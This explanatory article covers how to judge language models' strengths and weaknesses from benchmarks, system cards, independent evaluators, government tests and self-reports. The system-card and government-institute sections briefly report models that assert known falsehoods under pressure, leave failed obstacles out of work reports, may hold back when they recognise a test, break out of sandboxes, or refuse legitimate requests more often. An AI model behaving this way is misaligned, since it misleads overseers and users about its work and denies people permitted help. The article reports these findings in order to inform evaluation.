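# Finding out what a language model is good and bad at: published evaluations and the model's own account

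## What a capability profile is and how a self-report can be checked

Large language models are computer programs that learn to continue a piece of writing from very large collections of text. Current models also write software, solve mathematical problems and operate other programs. Developers train a model as a whole rather than building in these abilities one at a time, and then find out what it can do, mostly by giving it tasks and marking the results. Outside testers do the same, and much of what both groups find is public. It is easier to ask the model what it is good and bad at, but its own account does not always agree with the published evaluations.

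### Benchmarks, scores and the settings behind them

Most published evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Fodor (2025) points out in *Line Goes Up?* that these tasks resemble the work people care about but aren't identical to it, so a high score is informative only if there is reason to think it predicts performance on that work.

GPT-6 Astra is one example. OpenAI released it in September 2026, and version 6.2 followed in November. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems; 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games without instructions; and 100% on ExploitBench, a computer-security test. These scores show no weakness in mathematics, unfamiliar games or security.

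Other results change this picture. In notes on the same launch, the programmer Simon Willison lists a score of 42.4% on ExploitGym, which, judging by its name, should be closely related to ExploitBench. The 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is the highest of twelve results for the same model on that benchmark.

Those twelve differ in harness and effort setting. The harness is the software around a model during a test, which handles prompts, tools, memory and retries. The effort setting, chosen by a user or tester, controls how much computation the model uses on an answer. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports all twelve. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one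 request to the next and condensed long conversations so that earlier work stayed usable.

| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort affects scores a great deal in the Standard harness and hardly at all in the other. Even in the Standard harness, more effort does not always help, since Astra did worse at "low" than at "none". The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the bottom right cell, where Astra with no reasoning effort beats its own best Standard result by 34 points. An ARC-AGI-3 score therefore belongs to a combination of model, harness and effort setting, and quoting it without the harness and effort setting leaves out most of what determined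 it.

Scores also differ in what they measure. The ARC-AGI-3 score compares how many actions a model takes to solve a game with a human baseline, so it isn't the share of games solved. People can solve all of the games, yet OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones.

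Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can inflate any of these numbers, because the model may reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. The usual defence is a private test set, whose tasks or answers the testers withhold from the public so that nobody can train a model on them. FrontierMath keeps its problems unpublished for this reason, and ARC Prize obtained the twelve figures above on a set it calls semi-private.

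### From one number to a profile

A composite index is one number computed from several benchmark scores. Several organisations publish one, and it is a quick way to see which models are near the front. Like the scores it combines, an index depends on the settings used to run each model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis at max effort, but ties with its rivals at 62 when set to xhigh. The tied scores don't help a lawyer or a chemist choose among the models.

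A capability profile describes how well a model does on different kinds of task, as opposed to giving one overall score. There is no agreed list of kinds. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of drawing one up. A list of human cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, has only ten to twenty headings, but more research is needed to know whether a model that passes a memory test will do well at work that needs memory. Practical skills such as coding and writing are easier for a user to interpret, but one standard catalogue has 232 work activities and another has about 14,000 skills. A profile can also follow the tasks that people bring to deployed models, but it will then always lag behind use. Practical skills are the natural choice for someone with a particular job in mind.

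*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates a cognitive profile with eight dimensions for each of several systems. Semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings), language and social cognition rank among the strongest, while action planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight) rank among the weakest. The systems differ much more in overall level than in the order of their strengths. If that holds on other tests, one model's weak spots are a fair first guess at another's.

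### Jagged performance

A single score can't adequately describe a model's abilities, because models don't find tasks hard in the same order as people. A person who can solve problems in graduate physics can read a clock. But according to Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index of April 2026 cites a leading model that can solve such problems but reads analogue clocks correctly only about half the time. This unevenness, in which a model can be superhuman at one task and unreliable at a similar one, is called jagged performance. The phrase comes from a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked much the same. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) explains that a model can be very good on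 average and still be hard to use productively, because its user can't tell which tasks it will fail at.

The clock may already be out of date as an example. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, argues in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the gaps are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and have moved to taste and judgment. He asked the model to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It read Auden's published scholarship, annotated the poems with his remarks and produced a site covering 35 major works, in which Mollick and other AI models found no major errors. But when Mollick asked what a poem's rhythm and wording contributed, the model answered confidently without taking Auden's remarks into account. People would consider collecting Auden's comments and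 using them to be closely related tasks. The model did not notice the problem until Mollick pointed it out, after which the fix took minutes. This is one person's judgment about taste, and Mollick is unsure how much of the problem came from his instructions.

Measuring jaggedness requires a human baseline. Astra may have scored 100% on ExploitBench and only 42.4% on ExploitGym because ExploitGym is harder for everyone. Morris and colleagues convert each score into a distance from human performance, *z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*, where *x* is the model's score, *μ* the human average and *σ* the human standard deviation. They cap *z* at, for example, 3 in either direction so that one extreme score doesn't dominate the results. Their worked example uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model. It scored 13.2 on a mathematics competition, where experts averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5,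 so *z* = 1.99. It scored 41% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, where humans averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8, so *z* = −1.02.

The two *z* values average 0.49, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was not close to half a standard deviation better than people on either task. Morris and colleagues measure jaggedness as the standard deviation of the *z* values, which is 1.50 here and would be 0 for a model with the same *z* value on every task. For the later Gemini 3 Pro it falls to 0.91, because the model's puzzle score improved more than its mathematics score. These figures illustrate the method but don't settle anything about Gemini, because they cover only two tasks and only one of those used experts as the baseline.

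An apparent weakness in a profile can also come from the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*, but then scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support the same conclusion. The changes reduced the weakness but did not remove it, since 38.3% is still below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester.

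### Can do, usually does, says it can do

A question about how good a model is at something may be about its best performance, its usual performance, or its own account of its abilities. Evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

Someone asking whether a task is possible at all, or whether a model could be dangerous in the wrong hands, needs to know the model's best performance. Testers look for it with a favourable harness, high effort and several tries. In his notes, Willison reports that Astra scored 99.2% on a test of reverse-engineering software, "within four attempts". If the model had the same chance on every task and each attempt were independent, a success rate of 70% per attempt would be enough to produce that score, because 1 − 0.3⁴ = 0.992. A user who takes the first answer would then get a correct one about 70% of the time, while a user who can easily check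 answers and ask again would get one about 99% of the time.

A model's usual performance also depends on whether it understands the request. Mowshowitz complains that Astra 6.2 solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. This is his judgment and that of the users whose reactions he collected, and he does not quantify it. Because benchmarks state their tasks exactly, such a weakness could be serious in daily use but barely affect the scores.

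A model's self-report is what it says about its own abilities when asked. A sentence such as "I am strong at mathematics" is hard to check, because almost any result is consistent with it. An in-advance estimate, in which the model states its probability of success on a particular task before trying it, is easier to check. When Mollick told Fable 5.2 to start a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year, it put the chance of success at 20% to 40%. He stopped the experiment before there was a result, but one result would have shown little about the estimate's accuracy, since both success and failure are consistent with an estimate in that range. Checking a model's estimates requires comparing many of them with their outcomes.

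The best reason to ask a model about its own abilities would be privileged access, meaning information about itself that the model can use and an outside observer cannot. If a model had such access, its self-report could reveal a weakness that no benchmark covers. Without it, an outsider with the same knowledge of the model's past results could predict its failures just as well.

### Calibration and discrimination

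In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models in advance how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They switched off the models' hidden reasoning, since a model that reasons first can solve the task before it gives its estimate. Every model they tested was overconfident, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would not. A model's overconfidence and its ability to make this distinction are separate properties.

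| Task | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | success |
| 2 | 0.8 | failure |
| 3 | 0.8 | success |
| 4 | 0.7 | failure |
| 5 | 0.6 | failure |

Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match its actual success rates. A well-calibrated model succeeds at about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 0.7 probability of success. A model is overconfident when its average estimate is higher than its actual success rate, and the difference measures how overconfident it is. Here the estimates average 0.76 and the model succeeded at two tasks out of five, or 0.40, so it is overconfident by 36 percentage points. Estimates that are too high on some tasks can cancel estimates that are too low on others, so researchers also use the expected calibration error. This measure groups similar estimates, takes the absolute gap between the average estimate and the success rate in each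 group, and averages those gaps, weighted by group size.

Discrimination is how well the estimates rank successes above failures. The usual measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It can be worked out by counting pairs. Match every success with every failure, give a point when the success had the higher estimate, and half a point for a tie. Two successes and three failures make six pairs:

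- Task 1, at 0.9, beats all three failures: 3 points.
- Task 3, at 0.8, ties with task 2 and beats tasks 4 and 5: 2.5 points.

The AUROC is 5.5/6, or about 0.92. The model's numbers are far too high and its ranking is nearly right. (Five tasks are enough to show the arithmetic and far too few to judge a model. Had task 1 failed as well, the AUROC would have dropped to 0.625.)

Barkan and colleagues also tested models on financial decisions where calibration matters. They offered the models contracts that paid $1 for a success and cost $1 for a failure, so a contract was worth taking only if the chance of success was above 0.5. On the five tasks above, a model that acted on its own estimates would accept every contract, win two, lose three and end $1 down. Subtracting 0.36 from each estimate would leave only task 1 above 0.5, at 0.54, so the model would accept that one contract and end $1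 up. The ranking and the AUROC would stay the same. Working out how much to subtract requires a record of earlier results. Earning $2, the best possible result, would require better discrimination, because tasks 2 and 3 have the same estimate and no cut-off can separate them.

The opposite case is a model that answers 0.40 for every task. It has no overconfidence on these tasks and an AUROC of exactly 0.5. It would decline all five contracts and lose nothing, but its answers could not help anyone choose among the tasks.

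A user needs calibration when a decision depends on the size of the estimate, such as whether to let the model attempt a job where failure would have serious consequences, whether to pay a person instead, or how many of a hundred jobs the model is likely to complete. Discrimination is enough when only the order matters, as when an office can hand over ten jobs out of fifty and wants the ten safest, or a reviewer has time to read only a few of the model's answers and should start with those most likely to be wrong. Inflated estimates do no harm in these cases if they still rank the jobs or answers correctly.

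## Where capability profiles are published

There is no authoritative, up-to-date list of what language models do well and badly. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, a website that listed 644 models in September 2026, comes closest. But its main ranking uses tests that are mostly in English, and an overall rank doesn't show, for example, how honestly a model reports its own mistakes. Developers publish much longer descriptions of their models and admit weaknesses that few outsiders have looked for, but they also choose the tests and run most of them. International bodies survey AI as a whole, but too rarely to cover the model a reader is likely to be using.

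Any such list would also age quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models that Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI released between 9 and 18 November. The first was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic reported beat GPT-6 Astra by 49.1% to 42.8% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, according to Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, so Anthropic's comparison was now with an older OpenAI model.

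A reader therefore has to piece together a profile from what several publishers report. It makes sense to start with the developer's account, which is the earliest and most detailed, and then check how much of it outside testers confirm.

### Developers' system cards and launch posts

Large developers usually publish a launch post and a system card when they release a model. The launch post is an advertisement with benchmark charts. The system card is a long technical document about the tests that the developer and its partners ran before release. *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read*, a 2025 commentary, traces the idea of such cards to Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who wanted a "nutrition facts" label listing a model's training data, performance and known limitations. It complains that competition has turned the cards into reports on safety testing with the occasional benchmark added.

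That is only partly true of the current ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, including a 40-page chapter on capabilities. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and computer security, and only vetted organisations can use it directly. The chapter covers software engineering, mathematics, web search, charts, computer use, office work, law, health care, languages and the life sciences.

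Many of the weaknesses appear outside the "Capabilities" chapter. Anthropic puts its tests for whether the model invents facts in the chapter on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), and its list of the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers in the chapter on catastrophic risks.

The executive summary is the quickest place to find them. Anthropic reports there that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than the company's recent models. It more often follows instructions to assert something it knows is false if it judges the harm to be low. Without a search engine, it declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Its net score is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error. Further on, Anthropic mentions that the model's output quality varies by language.

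Anthropic ran most of these evaluations itself, but it took most figures for other companies' models from those companies' publications or public leaderboards. Two scores shown side by side may therefore come from different harnesses and effort settings.

The card for version 5.2, from November, contains more informative evidence, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants used Mythos 5.2 on two demanding scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

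No report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers with little bearing on the problem and overestimated how new a small variation on existing work was. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.2 is very good at literature review and computational analysis, but poor at judging novelty and which technical details matter.

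A scientist looking for a research assistant would learn more from that passage than from another benchmark score, but it is in the chapter on catastrophic risks, where few scientists would look. The weakness also seems to persist across models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, notes that Opus had not improved on several of the failings that limited Mythos 5.1 in biology, and it introduces the failures of judgment in Mythos 5.2 with the words "like previous models". The exercise covered only two scientific problems, so it is unknown whether the same failing appears in history or economics.

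OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site collects the company's system cards, including separate ones for its image, voice and cybersecurity models. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, alongside GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. The card's capability assessments cover biology and chemistry, computer security, and AI self-improvement, the fields in which OpenAI tracks dangerous abilities.

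OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and its October card for two smaller models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), each have a chapter on medical questions and another on invented facts. The test both cards list under "Hallucinations" uses cases that users had flagged. These are presumably harder than ordinary questions, so the error rate probably overstates how often the models are wrong in daily use. The rate is better suited to comparing one OpenAI model with the next.

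OpenAI is fairly open about what got worse in GPT-6.2. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes two regressions from the card. When reporting on their work, both new models more often leave out the obstacles they met, and in early tests they were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around their rules. The first regression matters to anyone who delegates work to a model, because a report of a finished job may omit the part that failed. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI for stating such things plainly but wishes it were more curious about why some scores fell.

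#### Which version a card describes

Even an accurate card may not describe the model as the reader will use it. In OpenAI's test on recent flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by tightening the default restrictions. Infobae reports that OpenAI acknowledges the new models are now less useful than the old one for permitted security work.

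Scores for Anthropic's Mythos are similarly a poor guide to what a Fable user will get on blocked topics. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when Fable 5.2 blocks a request about computer security, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 5 answers blocked requests about biology.

Even a model's name may not be enough to find the right results. Astra and Sol aren't available in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that a separate version, called simply GPT-6.2, runs there for paying users. In OpenAI's internal tests, it beat GPT-6 by 24.3 percentage points at understanding images but refused legitimate requests slightly more often. Someone who wants to know about the chatbot needs that version's results, not the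 ones in the Astra launch post.

Cards also change after publication. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs (OpenAI, 2026, change log). News reports and comparison sites may still show the original scores, so it is worth checking the card itself.

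#### What the launch posts select

Launch posts need more caution. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps, and 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. By these figures, GPT-6 Astra was already about level with Fable, 0.3 points ahead. The cost difference is more striking, but it depends on how the testers set up Fable. Mowshowitz points out that one chart shows Fable 5.2 at its max setting, where it is very expensive, and that the two companies' best scores are similar in most of the charts. A few charts include only OpenAI models. One benchmark, GDPval v2, is internal to OpenAI, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

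Anthropic also selects which results to emphasize. It introduced Mythos 5.2 as its most capable model for security engineering based on its own CVE Rediscovery test, in which a model looks for 1,829 vulnerabilities that others have already published. Mythos found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%, a difference of 8.3 percentage points that Anthropic presents as 10.2% more vulnerabilities. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) cites a footnote in which Anthropic says Mythos is roughly on par with Opus 5.5 on its other evaluations. The footnote is the better summary because it covers more tests than the headline claim. Anthropic still recommends Opus 5.5 for everyday tasks, although the new models beat it on nearly every test the company ran.

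A launch table can leave out competitors altogether. The main table in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) compares Sonnet 5 with two other Anthropic models and refers readers to the system card for the rest. Anthropic also states in the post that Sonnet 5 is much weaker at cybersecurity than its Opus models. This is useful to know, and Anthropic loses little by disclosing it, since it sells both.

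A developer's published results are more credible when they favor a competitor, because the developer has an incentive to leave them out. On AutomationBench, which tests the automation of office software, Anthropic's own table shows Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of Fable 5.2, 53.9% to 51.4%.

Google's headline claims for the Gemini 4 family, as TecAdmin collects them, are mostly about progress and price. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scores 57% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a test of work done through a computer's command line, up from 18.2% for its predecessor. Google says that Gemini 4 Neon comes close to Carbon's quality at a 32% lower cost per task, and cites Neon's third place on the Artificial Analysis index. The limits Google lists for Carbon are functions it lacks, such as generating images or audio, and they don't show a buyer which questions Carbon gets wrong. Competitors' tables and outside testers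 are more helpful for that than Google's launch claims.

### Independent evaluators

Artificial Analysis is a good place to look next because it publishes results quickly and covers nearly every developer. Its change log, for example, shows results for GPT-6 Astra at six effort settings, from no reasoning to max, on the day the model was released. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the current version (5.0) of its composite index, which combines nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Five of the tests, which carry 60% of the weight, are private.

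PYMNTS reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65, the highest on the index, and Google reports that Neon scored 61. Because the leaders are so close, their scores on the nine tests are more informative than their totals.

One of those tests, AA-Omniscience, has 3,000 factual questions, and Artificial Analysis scores accuracy and hallucination separately. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong ones, a change that a single score would hide. A reader who can check answers may prefer a model like that, but one who can't is better off with a model that answers "I don't know" more often.

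Artificial Analysis acknowledges the index's main gap, which is that it primarily tests English text. It measures other languages, images, speech, law, health and several kinds of office work separately. It also revises the index often. It announced versions 4.2 and 4.3 within four days of each other in September and had moved to 5.0 by November, dropping, among other things, a test of reasoning over long documents. Scores from September and November therefore aren't comparable, even for the same model.

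The developers' tables also share tests with the index, so the two are less independent than they look. OpenAI's launch post includes results from FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are both in the index, and from Artificial Analysis's own legal test. Anthropic's card for version 5.1 includes AA-Briefcase, a test of long office assignments that makes up 15% of the index. A good AA-Briefcase score in the card and a good index score are therefore partly the same result. A second run by an outsider still helps to confirm the score, but it doesn't measure performance on tasks that the benchmark leaves out.

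Epoch AI, a research organisation, also publishes a composite score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is mainly useful for following progress over time. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are level on it. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish similarly named scores in their system cards, but each company calculates its own version, so those figures are not Epoch's measurements.

METR, a non-profit research group, studies how much work AI systems can do without help. It is best known for its "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The tasks are mostly in software, where a program can check the result. METR also tests some models before release, and the developer publishes METR's conclusions in the system card on launch day.

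METR judged Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, and thought it probably could not fully automate Anthropic's research. But some of the evidence came from Anthropic, including the claim that the model solves most of an internal set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. Mowshowitz's impression in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* is that METR doesn't get to run many tests, and that its report comes close to relying on anecdotes. METR had also tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Its conclusions are an informed outside opinion and carry less weight than a full independent measurement would.

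ARC Prize covers a much narrower field, unfamiliar puzzles, and describes its test conditions unusually well. Its GPT-6.2 results show how much those conditions matter when choosing between two models. On ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scores 100% and Sol, the cheaper model, scores 98.2%. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 70.3% and Sol 54.9%. The Standard runs also cost more, at $24,200 for Astra compared with $4,100 with the adapter. A developer who plans to build a good harness can probably save money with Sol on tasks of this kind, while someone who will use the model with a minimal harness has more reason to pay for Astra.

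Public preference arenas rank models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arenas cover whatever people choose to ask, including requests in many languages, and the votes reflect qualities such as tone that benchmarks don't measure. However, voters can't penalise a mistake they don't notice, so a high rank is weak evidence of accuracy. It is also weak evidence of performance on long tasks, because a vote usually follows a short exchange.

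Reviews by working users fill part of that gap. In its launch post, OpenAI describes the writing of GPT-6.2 Astra as more direct and specific, with less filler. But Every, a company whose 30 staff try new models on their own coding, writing and design work before release, called the model "a real step back for writing" in a review that Mowshowitz quotes. Every also found that Astra stopped too soon when building a whole program. A team of 30 is a small sample with its own tastes. Still, none of the launch charts Mowshowitz lists mainly tests prose, and Every's verdict on the model's writing is better evidence than OpenAI's description of its own product.

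### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release, mainly to find out what they could do if misused or left unsupervised. Developers publish some of this work in their system cards. The card for GPT-6 Astra has sections on AISI's tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. AISI, METR and the firm Frontier Design all tested the model behind Fable and Mythos 5.2. The results usually come out on launch day and have little to do with ordinary uses such as spreadsheets, translation or essays.

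Outside tests of the same ability don't always agree. OpenAI measured a large gain in exploiting browser flaws between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI placed the new model at the frontier in cybersecurity, but the security firm Irregular found no improvement over the old one, according to Mowshowitz. These findings may be compatible. "At the frontier" compares the model with other companies' models and doesn't imply progress since September, and a model can improve on one kind of target without improving on others. Infobae adds that no model could break into a fully protected target or solve the 15 hardest challenges. The safest reading is that the new model is better at exploiting ordinary, recently disclosed flaws, with less sign of progress against well-defended systems.

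The results in biology are harder to reconcile. OpenAI's tests showed little change, Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found some improvements and some regressions. Two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. Mowshowitz suspects that Astra noticed it was being evaluated and held back. That is a guess, though OpenAI found that the new model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. Anthropic reports the same tendency in Fable and Mythos 5.2 and says it makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In fields where a model may have a motive to look less capable, a low score is weaker evidence of inability than it would be in a field like translation.

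The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce, is most useful to a reader who is considering a Chinese model. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks, covering security and censorship as well as skill. It appeared about six weeks after the newest of the three was released. The models are now old, but the report offers a kind of comparison that developers have little reason to publish about their own models. CAISI is a government body with an interest in the success of American companies, so its choice of comparisons deserves the same scrutiny as a developer's.

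### Surveys of the whole field

Three large surveys address what AI can and can't do in general, but all are too old to describe a model from November 2026.

- The second *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, came out in February 2026 and describes systems from 2025 and before.
- Stanford's AI Index, the source of the clock-reading example, came out in April 2026, before Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had released any of their current models.
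- The *AI Capability Indicators* of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, came out in June 2025 and rate the AI of late 2024.

The OECD's indicators are the closest thing to a general list of strengths and weaknesses. They consist of nine scales: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, and the fifth corresponds to the full range of human ability. Each level has a short description of what a system at that level can do, so a reader can see what a system can't yet do as well as what it can.

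The first edition put the AI of the time at level 2 or 3 on every scale. Language and creativity reached level 3. Problem solving was at level 2, and so was metacognition, which includes knowing the limits of one's own knowledge.

Those ratings can't guide a choice between models, because they describe the best AI available in each field, which might be a language model on one scale and a robot on another. They also predate several generations of the models in this section. The headings stay useful for longer, and someone drawing up a profile can check what evidence there is for each of the nine scales. Launch posts rarely have much on social interaction or metacognition.

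The AI Safety Report and the AI Index are more useful for finding studies than for finding scores. Both collect research that no developer would put in a launch post, and a reader can then check whether anyone has repeated a study with a newer model. A weakness described in either survey is worth testing for in a model released later, but it isn't evidence that the later model has it.

### What the law requires developers to document

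European law requires providers of language models to write much more documentation than the public gets to see. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, requires the provider to document how it tested the model and the results of its evaluations, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request. The provider must also give companies that build the model into their own products enough documentation for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Article 53 requires the provider to publish only one document about the model itself, a summary of the content used to train it.

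The most capable models fall under additional rules, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign the relevant chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and how they have dealt with them. They publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce those risks. These reports are something like official capability profiles, but ordinary users have no right to read them. Companies that build on a model have better access and can ask the provider for its documents, though providers of some open-source models are exempt.

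California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires more public disclosure. Developers of the most advanced models must publish a report with each new model that includes its intended uses and the languages it supports. The largest developers must also include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. In the card for version 5.1, Anthropic says it complies with this act and the EU's Code, among other regimes.

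Neither law requires a developer to tell the public how often its model invents facts or how well it handles a spreadsheet. Developers include capabilities chapters in system cards by choice, and they can drop a benchmark that makes a model look bad from the next card. When a test disappears, the reader should look for a result from someone other than the developer.

### Matching a question to a source

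Coding is the easiest subject to look up, because almost every publisher tests it. Languages other than English are the hardest to look up of the five subjects in the table below. Anthropic's card for version 5.1 has two multilingual tests, GMMLU and MILU, and Artificial Analysis runs a shortened version of GMMLU outside its index. Both tests use multiple-choice exam questions, GMMLU in a wide range of languages and MILU in those of India. They can show that a model understands a question in Polish or Tamil, but it could pass and still write clumsy Polish. Arena votes from speakers of the language help a little, and so does asking a native speaker to read some of the output.

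For computer security, AISI and the system cards mainly cover what a model could do without restrictions, rather than what it will do for an ordinary customer. For long tasks, METR's evidence comes mostly from software and research, so AA-Briefcase is more useful to someone interested in office work.

| Question | Start with | Check against | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0 results from Artificial Analysis | The developer's system card, and reviews by working programmers | Whether the model finishes large projects |
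| Factual reliability | AA-Omniscience, reading accuracy and hallucination separately | The hallucination section of the system card, often outside the capabilities chapter | Specialist subjects and errors in long documents |
| Long tasks | METR for software and research, AA-Briefcase for office work | Agents' Last Exam in OpenAI's launch post, with attention to effort settings | Work whose quality is hard to check |
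| Cybersecurity | AISI's findings, in the system card or published separately | The card's own security tests, and its account of what the safeguards block | What an ordinary customer can get the model to do |
| Languages other than English | The multilingual section of the system card | Separate multilingual results from Artificial Analysis, and arena rankings by language | Quality of writing, especially in smaller languages |

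## Turning published scores into a list of strengths and weaknesses

A composite index hides weaknesses, because a good result on one test makes up for a bad one on another. Looking at the separate scores avoids this problem. It is harder to tell whether a low score is a weakness, because some tests are so difficult that every model does badly on them. Researchers have found ways to correct for a test's difficulty, and some have tried to work out from the scores alone how many separate abilities language models have.

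### How the Artificial Analysis index adds up

In version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, each of the four categories counts for a quarter of the total. The table shows the weights of the nine tests, with scores for two invented models that have the same total. AA-Omniscience has two rows because its two scores enter the index separately.

| Test | What the model does | Weight | Model A | Model B | Effect on B's total |
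|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office assignments | 15% | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated office software | 5% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source programs | 15% | 60 | 44 | −2.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work on a computer's command line | 10% | 80 | 73 | −0.7 |
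| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work on the command line | 15% | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics | 10% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual questions | 10% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding hallucination | The same questions | 5% | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| HLE-Diamond | Hard questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge | 10% | 40 | 71 | +3.1 |
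| Total | | 100% | 56.0 | 56.0 | 0 |

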